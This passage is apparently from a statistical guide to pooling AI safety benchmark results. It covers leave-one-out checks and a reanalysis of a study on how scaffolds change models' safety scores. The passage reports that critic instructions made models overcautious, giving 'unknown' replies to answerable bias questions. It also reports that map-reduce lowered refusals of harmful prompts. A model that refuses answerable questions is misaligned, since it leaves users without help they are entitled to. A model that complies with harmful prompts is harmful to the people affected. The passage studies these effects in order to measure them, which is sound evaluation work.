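An outlying battery may also be the most informative one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) removed each of nine agent benchmarks in turn and found that its results were sensitive to one of them, CORE-Bench Hard. It interpreted this as a lack of redundancy among the most informative benchmarks in the set. The other benchmarks could not easily replace what CORE-Bench Hard measured, which is a reason to add similar tests rather than drop it.

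The analyst should look for a specific explanation in this order:

1. **Scoring fault.** Check whether the judge labelled the replies correctly under both conditions.
2. **Item fault.** Look for broken, duplicated or closely related prompts.
3. **Different construct.** Decide whether the battery measures something outside the question that the average is supposed to answer.
4. **Real effect.** If none of these explains the result, treat it as real.

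The analyst should check scoring first, because this takes little work and scoring errors can produce an apparent effect where none exists. In the 500-item battery used earlier, a person would read replies to only the 35 items whose labels changed, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. The reviewer should also sample unchanged items, because a judge that misses harm in both conditions can hide a real change. Other common causes of a false effect include replies cut off by a length limit and answers that the scoring software could not parse. If rescoring removes the effect, the analyst should correct the data and keep the battery.

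A fault in the test items may affect the standard error more than the effect. Suppose most of the newly unsafe replies to jailbreaks came from one template, and a clustered calculation doubles the standard error from 1.5 to 3.0 pp. The deleted residual would fall from 3.2 to 1.6, and the five-battery average would fall to 1.15 pp, with an upper limit of 2.01 pp. The copy would still narrowly fail, and the analyst would have reached that result by correcting an error, without discarding evidence.

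Test items can also be faulty because they overlap with a model's training data. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu compares general-purpose language models with guards, which are models trained to detect harmful content. Two guards, WildGuard and Aegis, had been trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks that share their names. Hu kept those results but reported them separately.

The same study gives a good example of excluding a battery because it measures a different construct. Its Ethics benchmark tests judgments about whether everyday actions are morally wrong, which the guards are not designed to make. Hu therefore left Ethics out of the comparison with guards but kept it when comparing general-purpose models. The reason is based on the content of the items, so it would apply whatever the scores had been.

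An evaluator who was willing to average all five batteries before seeing the results can't justify removing only the worst-scoring one by saying it measures a different construct. The evaluator should also apply the same checks to the other batteries, because a faulty judge could just as easily have hidden an increase in biased replies.

If the jailbreak effect passes these checks, it stays in the main analysis. The evaluator can report the four-battery result after the main result with an accurate label, such as "average increase on the batteries other than jailbreaks: 1.03 pp", but it does not answer the evaluator's original question.

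The externally controlled trials study reported a similar result clearly. Its original analysis concluded that patients from different ethnic groups had comparable responses. When the researchers dropped one of the four Asian data sources, the estimated difference in one parameter moved from −0.024 to −0.043, and its 95% interval, −0.081 to −0.008, no longer included zero. A second parameter changed in the same way. They kept the source in the main analysis and reported that the conclusion depended on including it.

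### Pairs that mask each other

Masking occurs when two unusual batteries make each other look normal. Suppose the evaluator adds a second jailbreak battery to the example, with the same result as the first, 6.0 pp with a standard error of 1.5 pp. Removing one still leaves the other in the pool, so the remaining five batteries have the same average (1.85 pp) and tau (1.33 pp) as the original five. The removed battery's deleted residual is only 1.9, compared with 3.2 when there was just one jailbreak battery.

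None of the six single removals would now change the verdict, but it still depends on the jailbreak results. Removing both jailbreak batteries would leave the same four as before and bring the upper limit down to 1.88 pp. An analyst who removed only one battery at a time would miss this and might conclude that the verdict was robust. However, when two independent batteries give the same high result, it is less likely to come from a fault in one of them.

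With so few batteries, the analyst can remove each pair in turn. Six batteries have 15 pairs, and the original five have ten. The copy passes in two of those ten cases, when the analyst removes jailbreaks together with either truthfulness or sycophancy.

Testing all pairs adds comparisons, so some will change the verdict by chance. It is usually more informative to remove families of batteries, chosen in advance because they share a feature that could cause a common error. A family might be all the batteries that use the same judge, draw on the same prompt collection or use the same jailbreak templates.

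Gringras used family removal in a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety. In one set of checks, Gringras left out XSTest and OR-Bench together, which makes sense because both include harmless prompts that a cautious model may refuse. With only XSTest removed, OR-Bench could still shift the result in the same direction.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines capability benchmarks into one scale, and its results are sensitive to which benchmarks it includes. It tested this with random subsets and by comparing benchmarks that AI developers optimise for with those they do not, because optimisation was a suspected cause of distortion. A safety evaluator could similarly separate batteries whose items were public before the model was trained from those released later.

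Removing a family of related batteries leaves less data than removing one. If the jailbreak and harmful-request batteries in the example used the same underlying requests, the analyst would remove both. The average damage across the remaining three is 1.05 pp, almost the same as when only the jailbreak battery is removed. The copy fails again because the interval is wider, which raises the upper limit from 1.88 to 2.06 pp.

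### How removal widens the interval

Even if all the batteries agree perfectly, removing one makes the average less precise. The table shows how much wider the interval becomes when the batteries have equal standard errors and tau stays the same. The modified Hartung-Knapp figures also require the correction factor q to be at most 1 before and after the removal.

| Number of batteries | Ordinary interval | Modified Hartung-Knapp interval |
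|---|---|---|
| 6 reduced to 5 | 1.10 times as wide | 1.18 times as wide |
| 5 reduced to 4 | 1.12 times | 1.28 times |
| 4 reduced to 3 | 1.15 times | 1.56 times |
| 3 reduced to 2 | 1.22 times | 3.62 times |

A model that narrowly passes when all batteries are included may therefore fail after any one is removed. That would show that the evaluation was barely precise enough for the model to pass, but not that one battery was unusual. The change in the average helps distinguish these explanations. A change from failing to passing is harder to attribute to lost data, because losing data alone would widen the interval. In the running example, the upper limit falls because the average drops and the estimate of tau goes to zero.

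*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much of the change in a leave-one-out result can come from the smaller sample. Its pooled analysis covered 1,600 items from four language models, including 1,000 from GLM-5.3, and gave a test statistic (z) of 5.19. Removing GLM-5.3 reduced z to 2.24, which was still significant (p = 0.025), while removing any other model left z at 4.80 or more.

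If the effect had been equally strong in every model, losing 1,000 items would have reduced z to roughly 5.19 × √(600/1,600), or 3.2. Most of the drop therefore came from having less data, although the association also seems weaker in the other three models. The drop alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 behaved very differently.

### With three batteries, only two remain

The problem is worst with three batteries. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), Agrawal and Mamidi tested three automated judges (Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider) that return a choice or a score without written reasoning. They collected 702,000 judgments of humour, helpfulness and summaries while changing details such as the order of the options or a claim about who wrote the text.

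Agrawal and Mamidi pooled each of 45 effects across three datasets, one for each type of text. They used REML to estimate tau and the modified Hartung-Knapp method for the intervals. Leaving out each dataset in turn produced another 135 estimates, each based on two datasets. They published these estimates in electronic files and treated them as descriptive.

One pool measured how far Jev's choices moved towards a text when a note claimed that 80% of previous readers preferred it. The effects were 13.5 pp for humour, 13.7 pp for helpfulness and 12.7 pp for summaries. This was the only one of the 45 pooled effects to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. We can recalculate the removals approximately from the published intervals:

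| Dataset left out | Average effect of reader endorsements (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 12.0 to 14.7 |
| Humour | 13.2 | 6.9 to 19.6 |
| Helpfulness | 13.1 | 7.8 to 18.4 |
| Summaries | 13.6 | 11.1 to 16.2 |

Leaving out one battery barely changes the average but makes the interval two to five times as wide. With one degree of freedom, the t value is 12.71, so two datasets that differ by 1 pp can give an interval of more than 6 pp on either side. The effect measured here is large enough that every interval still excludes zero. For a safety effect of 1 or 2 pp, the intervals would almost always include zero.

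In another pool, the averages are more informative than the intervals. Labelling a text as written by a human instead of an AI raised Clef Flash's preference for it by 3.6 pp for humour and 32.1 pp for summaries, but lowered it by 0.2 pp for helpfulness. The pooled effect was 11.8 pp, with an interval from −32.2 to 55.8 pp. Leaving out summaries lowers the average to about 1.7 pp. Leaving out either of the other two datasets instead raises it to between 16 and 18 pp.

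This instability confirms that 11.8 pp describes none of the three datasets well, but a reader could see this from the separate effects. With three batteries, a table of individual results is usually more useful than a leave-one-out analysis.

### Errors that survive every removal

Safety-Flag applied leave-one-out analysis to a larger set of seven benchmarks. Hu converted them all into the same task, in which a model decides whether to flag content as unsafe. Each benchmark contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful and half harmless. Hu then ranked five general-purpose models and repeated the ranking seven times, leaving out a different benchmark each time.

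The rankings by F1, a measure of overall classification performance, stayed the same whichever battery was removed. The rankings by error direction, which is the rate of false alarms minus the rate of missed harm, also stayed the same. The ranking by calibration, or how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, was less stable. Its rank correlation with the ranking based on all the batteries fell to 0.70 without Aegis and to 0.90 after each of four other removals.

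With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means two neighbours swapped places, and 0.70 means one model moved past two others. Some swapping is unsurprising, because two models had nearly equal calibration errors of 0.195 and 0.197. The stable rankings involved much larger gaps. For example, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful content. Removing one of the seven benchmarks could hardly reverse that difference, but we can infer little from this about whether a change of 1 or 2 percentage points from compression would be equally stable.

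A stable overall result can also hide an exception. Across all seven benchmarks, Mistral-7B made far more false alarms (40%) than misses (10%), but on BeaverTails it made more misses (38%) than false alarms (22%). Its overall tendency stayed the same whichever benchmark Hu removed, but an operator whose users produce content like that in BeaverTails would need to know about the exception.

The most serious limitation is that removing batteries cannot reveal an error they all share. Safety-Flag may have such an error, because all seven benchmarks used the same prompt, in which the letter A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks, the model's main type of error reversed in four of the 12 combinations. On Ethics, OLMo-2-7B originally missed 80% of harmful items and raised false alarms on 3% of harmless ones. After the swap, it missed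 2% and raised false alarms on 73%.

The original pattern remained no matter which benchmark was removed, but it depended partly on which letter came first. Changing the prompt revealed this problem because the benchmarks all used the same prompt. To check for other shared errors, an evaluator must likewise vary the judge, the server settings or the compressed copy.

### Dropping individual results

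Leaving out one battery at a time may not show that a verdict depends on a few items. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested leaderboards, most of which rank models by combining votes on pairs of replies. They looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model.

Checking every possible subset of votes would take too long. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, an example MIT News gives in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. Refitting confirms any reversal the method finds, but the approximation can miss others.

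| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A strong language model labeled both votes atypical. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that many influential votes may have been user errors. MT-bench was much less sensitive, possibly because it uses carefully designed questions and expert annotators.

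User error is only part of the explanation, because the basketball ranking was also sensitive, and basketball scores are not a matter of opinion. When the top two competitors are almost tied, removing a few well-chosen results can reverse their order even if every result is correct. In a presentation of the work, Huang and colleagues pass on a suggestion from earlier research that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data can change it. Such sensitivity is a good reason to investigate, but the 1% rule would be too strict as a general test, because a correct finding from a very large dataset can fail it if the effect is small.

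An evaluator can run the same check on a safety battery by hand. In the 500-item battery, where the increase was 3.0 pp, removing four of the 25 newly unsafe items leaves the lower end of the interval just above zero. Removing a fifth item reduces the increase to 2.0 pp, with an interval of −0.1 to 4.2 pp. The conclusion that the battery detected some damage depends on five items, or 1% of the total.

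This is a worst case because the analyst chose items that all pointed in the same direction. Random error is unlikely to remove five such items and nothing else, and the original interval already allows for random error. The check is more relevant to labelling mistakes, since mislabelling just five safe replies as unsafe could have produced the significant result. Someone should read the 25 newly unsafe replies before reporting that result.

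## Reanalysing a published study of four safety benchmarks

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* is a good test of the whole procedure because it reports a pooled result and the effect on each benchmark. It tests the effect of adding a scaffold, the software around a language model that controls what prompts the model receives, what tools it can use and how its answers are combined. Rosser and Foerster (2025) note in *AgentBreeder* that combining models into multi-agent scaffolds often improves performance on complex tasks, but that researchers have not thoroughly explored the effect on safety.

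Gringras compared three scaffolds with a direct call, in which the model receives a question and answers it:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold sends the model's first answer to a critic, which is the same model with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model can then revise its answer once.
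- Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, has separate model calls (workers) answer them, and combines the results in a final call.

The study tested six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They answered 817 items from TruthfulQA, 800 from BBQ, 500 on sycophancy, and 500 from XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras treats as one benchmark. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

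Some earlier figures are out of date, including the total of 62,808 responses given in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a forum post about the study. The study's October 2026 version leaves out 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from the wrong Gemini model, so its sycophancy results cover only five models.

Effects in this study are changes in the percentage of safe responses, so a negative number means the scaffold was less safe than the direct call. Gringras set a margin of 2 pp in advance and judged a scaffold equivalent to the direct call if the 90% interval for its effect lay entirely between −2 and 2 pp. A 90% interval is the usual choice because equivalence requires two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

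Of all the responses to direct calls, 75.9% were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The two smaller declines were statistically significant but also met the test for equivalence.

### Effects on each benchmark

Gringras also published an effect and a 90% interval for each scaffold on each benchmark. Dividing the interval's width by 3.29 gives the standard error (SE). Dividing by 3.92, the divisor for a 95% interval, would make Cochran's Q 42% too large.

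| Benchmark | ReAct (pp) | Multi-agent (pp) | Map-reduce (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 (−0.72 to 0.31), SE 0.31 | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48), SE 0.64 | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52), SE 0.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.28 (−1.13 to 1.70), SE 0.86 | 2.06 (0.85 to 3.31), SE 0.75 | 0.24 (−1.54 to 2.07), SE 1.10 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.63 (−0.06 to 1.29), SE 0.41 | 4.13 (3.20 to 5.12), SE 0.58 | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14), SE 0.73 |
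| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13), SE 0.69 | −0.48 (−1.24 to 0.28), SE 0.46 | 6.68 (5.04 to 8.35), SE 1.01 |

These effects cover only the items that a model answered under both conditions, so they differ slightly from the changes in the overall rates. For example, the change in sycophancy under map-reduce is 0.4 pp overall and 0.24 pp on the items answered under both conditions.

The multi-agent scaffold is equivalent to the direct call when results are averaged across the four benchmarks, but XSTest/OR-Bench is the only individual benchmark where the two are equivalent. The scaffold made BBQ results much worse and TruthfulQA results better. ReAct lowered XSTest/OR-Bench results by 5.2 percentage points, which its average doesn't show, while its effects on the other three benchmarks are all within the margin.

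Gringras tested whether the scaffolds' effects varied between benchmarks and got a chi-squared value of 938 with 9 degrees of freedom. If the effects did not vary, the expected value would be about 9. Gringras therefore treats the benchmark results as primary and the pooled figures as a summary index. The forum post goes further and calls the multi-agent scaffold's aggregate equivalence "misleading".

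### Recalculating the heterogeneity

The study does not report Q, tau or I-squared for each scaffold, so we calculated the values below from the published intervals, using the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau and the modified Hartung-Knapp interval.

| Recalculated statistic | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Q (3 degrees of freedom) | 197 | 511 |
| I-squared | 98% | 99% |
| Tau | 4.8 pp | 10.1 pp |
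| 95% interval for tau (Q-profile) | 2.8 to 19 pp | 6.3 to 42 pp |
| Average weighted by responses (90% interval) | −0.8 pp (−1.3 to −0.3) | −7.6 pp (−8.2 to −6.9) |
| Random-effects average (90% interval) | −0.5 pp (−6.4 to 5.5) | −5.2 pp (−18.5 to 8.0) |

ReAct has a Q of 57, so the three values add up to 765. This total is roughly comparable to Gringras's 938, which also has 9 degrees of freedom, but the three scaffolds share one set of direct calls, and Gringras's test uses log odds instead of percentage points. Changing the scale could not make the benchmarks agree, because some effects are positive and others negative.

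Four benchmarks usually provide little information about heterogeneity, but these effects differ too much, relative to their standard errors, for random error to be a plausible explanation. Even the lower limit for tau under the multi-agent scaffold, 2.8 pp, is larger than the equivalence margin. The upper limits are very imprecise, as we would expect with three degrees of freedom.

The disagreement comes mostly from pairs of benchmarks on opposite sides of the average, not from a single outlier. Under map-reduce, TruthfulQA contributes 46% of Q and XSTest/OR-Bench 43%. Under the multi-agent scaffold, BBQ contributes 63% and TruthfulQA 31%.

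Gringras's response-weighted average gives BBQ and TruthfulQA about 32% of the weight each, XSTest/OR-Bench 19% and sycophancy 17%. The average describes the effect on these four benchmarks in those proportions, and its narrow interval suits that purpose. Our recalculated multi-agent interval, −1.3 to −0.3 pp, almost matches the published −1.4 to −0.3 pp. For map-reduce, we get −7.6 pp instead of the published −7.3 pp, mainly because XSTest/OR-Bench improved less among the items answered under both conditions.

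The random-effects interval for the multi-agent scaffold extends well beyond 2 percentage points in both directions, so the study does not establish that a critic is harmless on safety benchmarks in general.

Even for these four benchmarks, the result of the equivalence test depends on how many items came from each one. If Gringras had used 1,600 BBQ items instead of 800 and measured the same effects, the multi-agent average would have been −2.4 pp and the scaffold would have failed the test. If the benchmarks are weighted equally, the average is −0.5 pp (−1.0 to 0.0) and the scaffold passes.

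### Leaving out each benchmark

For the multi-agent scaffold, the equivalence column applies the study's rule to the response-weighted average after each removal.

| Benchmark left out | Response-weighted average (pp, 90% interval) | Equivalent within 2 pp? | Random-effects average (pp, 90% interval) | Tau (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) | Yes | −0.5 (−6.4 to 5.5) | 4.8 |
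| BBQ | 2.3 (1.7 to 2.9) | No | 1.9 (−2.5 to 6.3) | 2.5 |
| Sycophancy | −1.4 (−1.95 to −0.8) | Yes, narrowly | −1.3 (−11.2 to 8.6) | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 (−3.8 to −2.6) | No | −2.0 (−10.4 to 6.4) | 4.6 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −0.9 (−1.5 to −0.3) | Yes | −0.5 (−11.4 to 10.5) | 6.4 |

The equivalence result holds in two of the four removals. Without TruthfulQA, the whole interval lies below −2 pp, so the scaffold would count as harmful by more than the margin. Without BBQ, the scaffold fails the equivalence test because its average improvement may exceed 2 pp. The original result of −0.8 pp is small because a large decline and a large improvement mostly cancel out. The wider intervals that come from removing data can't explain either failure, since the averages themselves moved by more than 2 pp.

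Gringras's main robustness check used 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of treating unreadable answers. Some left out the sycophancy benchmark and some left out XSTest/OR-Bench, but none left out BBQ or TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks whose removal changes the multi-agent verdict. The check was based on odds ratios and statistical significance rather than equivalence, but testing whether the verdict is stable requires removing each of the four benchmarks in turn.

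The verdict on ReAct is more stable. ReAct remains equivalent when any one of BBQ, sycophancy or XSTest/OR-Bench is left out. Without TruthfulQA, the recalculated interval reaches −2.1 pp, which is too close to the equivalence margin to tell from rounded figures whether the verdict holds.

Map-reduce gives a different pattern:

| Benchmark left out | Response-weighted average (pp, 90% interval) | Random-effects average (pp, 90% interval) | Tau (pp) |
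|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.6 (−8.2 to −6.9) | −5.2 (−18.5 to 8.0) | 10.1 |
| BBQ | −7.2 (−8.1 to −6.4) | −4.2 (−29.3 to 21.0) | 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −9.1 (−9.8 to −8.4) | −7.0 (−29.0 to 15.0) | 10.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.9 (−2.7 to −1.2) | −0.5 (−14.8 to 13.8) | 8.4 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −11.0 (−11.7 to −10.3) | −9.2 (−25.7 to 7.4) | 8.4 |

Removing any one benchmark does not make map-reduce equivalent to the direct call, but removing TruthfulQA cuts the average decline by about three quarters, to 1.9 pp. That average is still a poor summary because it combines an 8.3 pp decline on BBQ with a 6.7 pp improvement on XSTest/OR-Bench. I-squared stays at about 95% or higher for both scaffolds whichever benchmark is removed, so no single benchmark accounts for all the disagreement.

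### Answer options lost during decomposition

These calculations identify TruthfulQA as the main source of the map-reduce decline but do not explain it. Gringras recorded the text that each model call received to find the cause. TruthfulQA and BBQ are multiple-choice tests, but the workers saw only their own sub-questions. Answer-option labels appeared in 75 of the 150 questions that the scaffold split up, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts it sent to workers. The final call received the original question with its options, along with answers that the workers had written without seeing those options.

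Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and tested five models on 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. Across all five models, the published counts add up to 85.4% safe answers with direct calls, 68.1% with map-reduce and 78.4% with map-reduce and the options restored. The missing options therefore seem to explain around 60% of the decline on these items. That figure is uncertain because the note alone may have helped and Gringras ran the restored version separately.

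Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain why map-reduce lowered scores. When Gringras asked models to reason step by step while keeping the question intact, their scores changed by −0.4 to 5.5 pp. Map-reduce lowered scores on the same 200 items by 5.5 to 30 pp, depending on the model.

Lost options do not fully explain the differences between benchmarks. The sycophancy test is also multiple choice, but map-reduce hardly changed its average or the average on a separate multiple-choice test of facts about AI, which Gringras used as a control. Almost 31% of answers on the control test switched between right and wrong, but the switches nearly cancelled out, for a net change of −0.8 pp.

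Given this cause, the −19 pp on TruthfulQA matters more for some applications than for others. An application that sends multiple-choice questions through this scaffold would get more wrong answers. Open-ended questions have no answer options to lose, so the result may greatly overstate the risk for a chatbot whose users write them. Neither case justifies dropping TruthfulQA from the study's main analysis, but an evaluator could fix the scaffold and test it again.

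Answer format can cause heterogeneity even without a scaffold. In another experiment, Gringras gave five models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | 19.6 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | 4.8 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | 5.7 pp |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
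| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

Software scored the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so part of each difference may come from scoring. Because the differences vary in size and direction, an analyst cannot correct for format by adding a constant. Two batteries that test the same harm could disagree just because one uses multiple choice and the other uses open-ended questions. The format also changed the sycophancy ranking, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest on multiple choice and Opus 4.6 on open-ended questions.

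### Critics that help on one benchmark and harm another

The multi-agent scaffold kept the answer options, so its effects need another explanation. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that the passage does not say. The passage answers the rest. With a critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the others, and this fall accounts for all of the overall decline on BBQ.

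Gringras tested whether the wording of the review instructions could cause this by running chains of four model calls that differed only in those instructions. Strong instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 pp. On questions whose passage gave the answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 pp. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy never changed by more than 4 pp. The instructions therefore seem to matter more than the number of calls. However, these results are descriptive, and Gringras did not run the preregistered tests.

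This suggests that the critic made models more reluctant to give an answer about a person, even when the passage supported one. An evaluator might reasonably count this as a loss of usefulness rather than an increase in social bias, but such reluctance and reliance on stereotypes both lower the same BBQ score.

The improvement on XSTest/OR-Bench under map-reduce is similarly ambiguous. Of the benchmark's 500 prompts, 375 are harmless and a model should refuse the other 125. Map-reduce reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 13.7 pp. Since the overall score rose by only 8.4 pp, refusals of harmful prompts must have fallen too, by roughly 7 pp by our calculation. Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from 94.4% to 83.2%. An evaluator mainly concerned with harmful compliance would therefore consider this result worse, even though the overall score improved, because opposite changes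 within the battery partly cancel.

Scoring could also have produced false patterns. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings that a judge model scored differently. In a test of commercial agent frameworks, faulty software mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer choice, which widened the gap between two frameworks from 15 to 48 percentage points. Gringras found the error by reading the responses, after the robustness checks had missed it.

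### Opposite effects in different models

Each benchmark effect is itself an average over models. Map-reduce changed sycophancy results by only 0.4 pp overall, but the separate models moved much further:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 1.2 pp |
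| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 3.3 pp |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 18.8 pp |

Removing benchmarks from the pooled analysis would not reveal these opposite effects. The multi-agent scaffold is also equivalent to the direct call on average, but three of the six models changed by nearly twice the equivalence margin. Across all benchmarks, Llama 4 improved by 3.8 pp with a critic, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 pp. A company should therefore repeat the analysis for the model it plans to use.

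The published intervals also describe only these six models. Gringras calculated them by resampling test items, so they account for the choice of questions but not the choice of models. Opus 4.6 is a further complication because Gringras used it to build much of the testing software. Without Opus, the map-reduce decline shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 pp but remains clear, while the small declines for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant.

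The scaffolds were simple versions without web search or memory, and their internal prompts were part of the treatment. Another map-reduce system might keep the answer options and do much less damage. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, so the results may not apply to deception or help with weapons.

### Reliability of a composite score

Gringras also asked whether an average over benchmarks can rank models reliably. The measure is the generalizability coefficient, G. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* defines it for people taking a set of tasks. With models in place of people, it becomes

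G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance of the composite)

The variance between models measures consistent differences in their safety scores. The error variance measures how much the models' relative positions would shift with a different selection of benchmarks and scaffolds. According to *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory*, G runs from 0 to 1, with higher values indicating greater reliability, and is suited to decisions about relative standing.

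The G estimate of 0.251 for the four-benchmark composite implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 pp for consistent differences between models and about 4.5 pp for error. Gringras projects that G would rise to only 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

The 95% interval, from 0 to 0.879, is wide largely because the calculation used only five models, leaving out Gemini because it was missing sycophancy results. The composite could therefore be useless for ranking models or very good at it. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Without sycophancy, G rises to 0.58, though its interval still starts at zero. The forum post reported a G of 0.000 and concluded that no composite of these benchmarks had any reliability. That conclusion was too strong even given the post's own results, because the interval reached 0.752.

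A scaffold's average effect can be estimated precisely even when G is low, because G concerns differences between models, whereas the scaffold's effect comes from comparing each model with itself. The four benchmarks could rank the models unreliably and still show that map-reduce lowered the models' average score.
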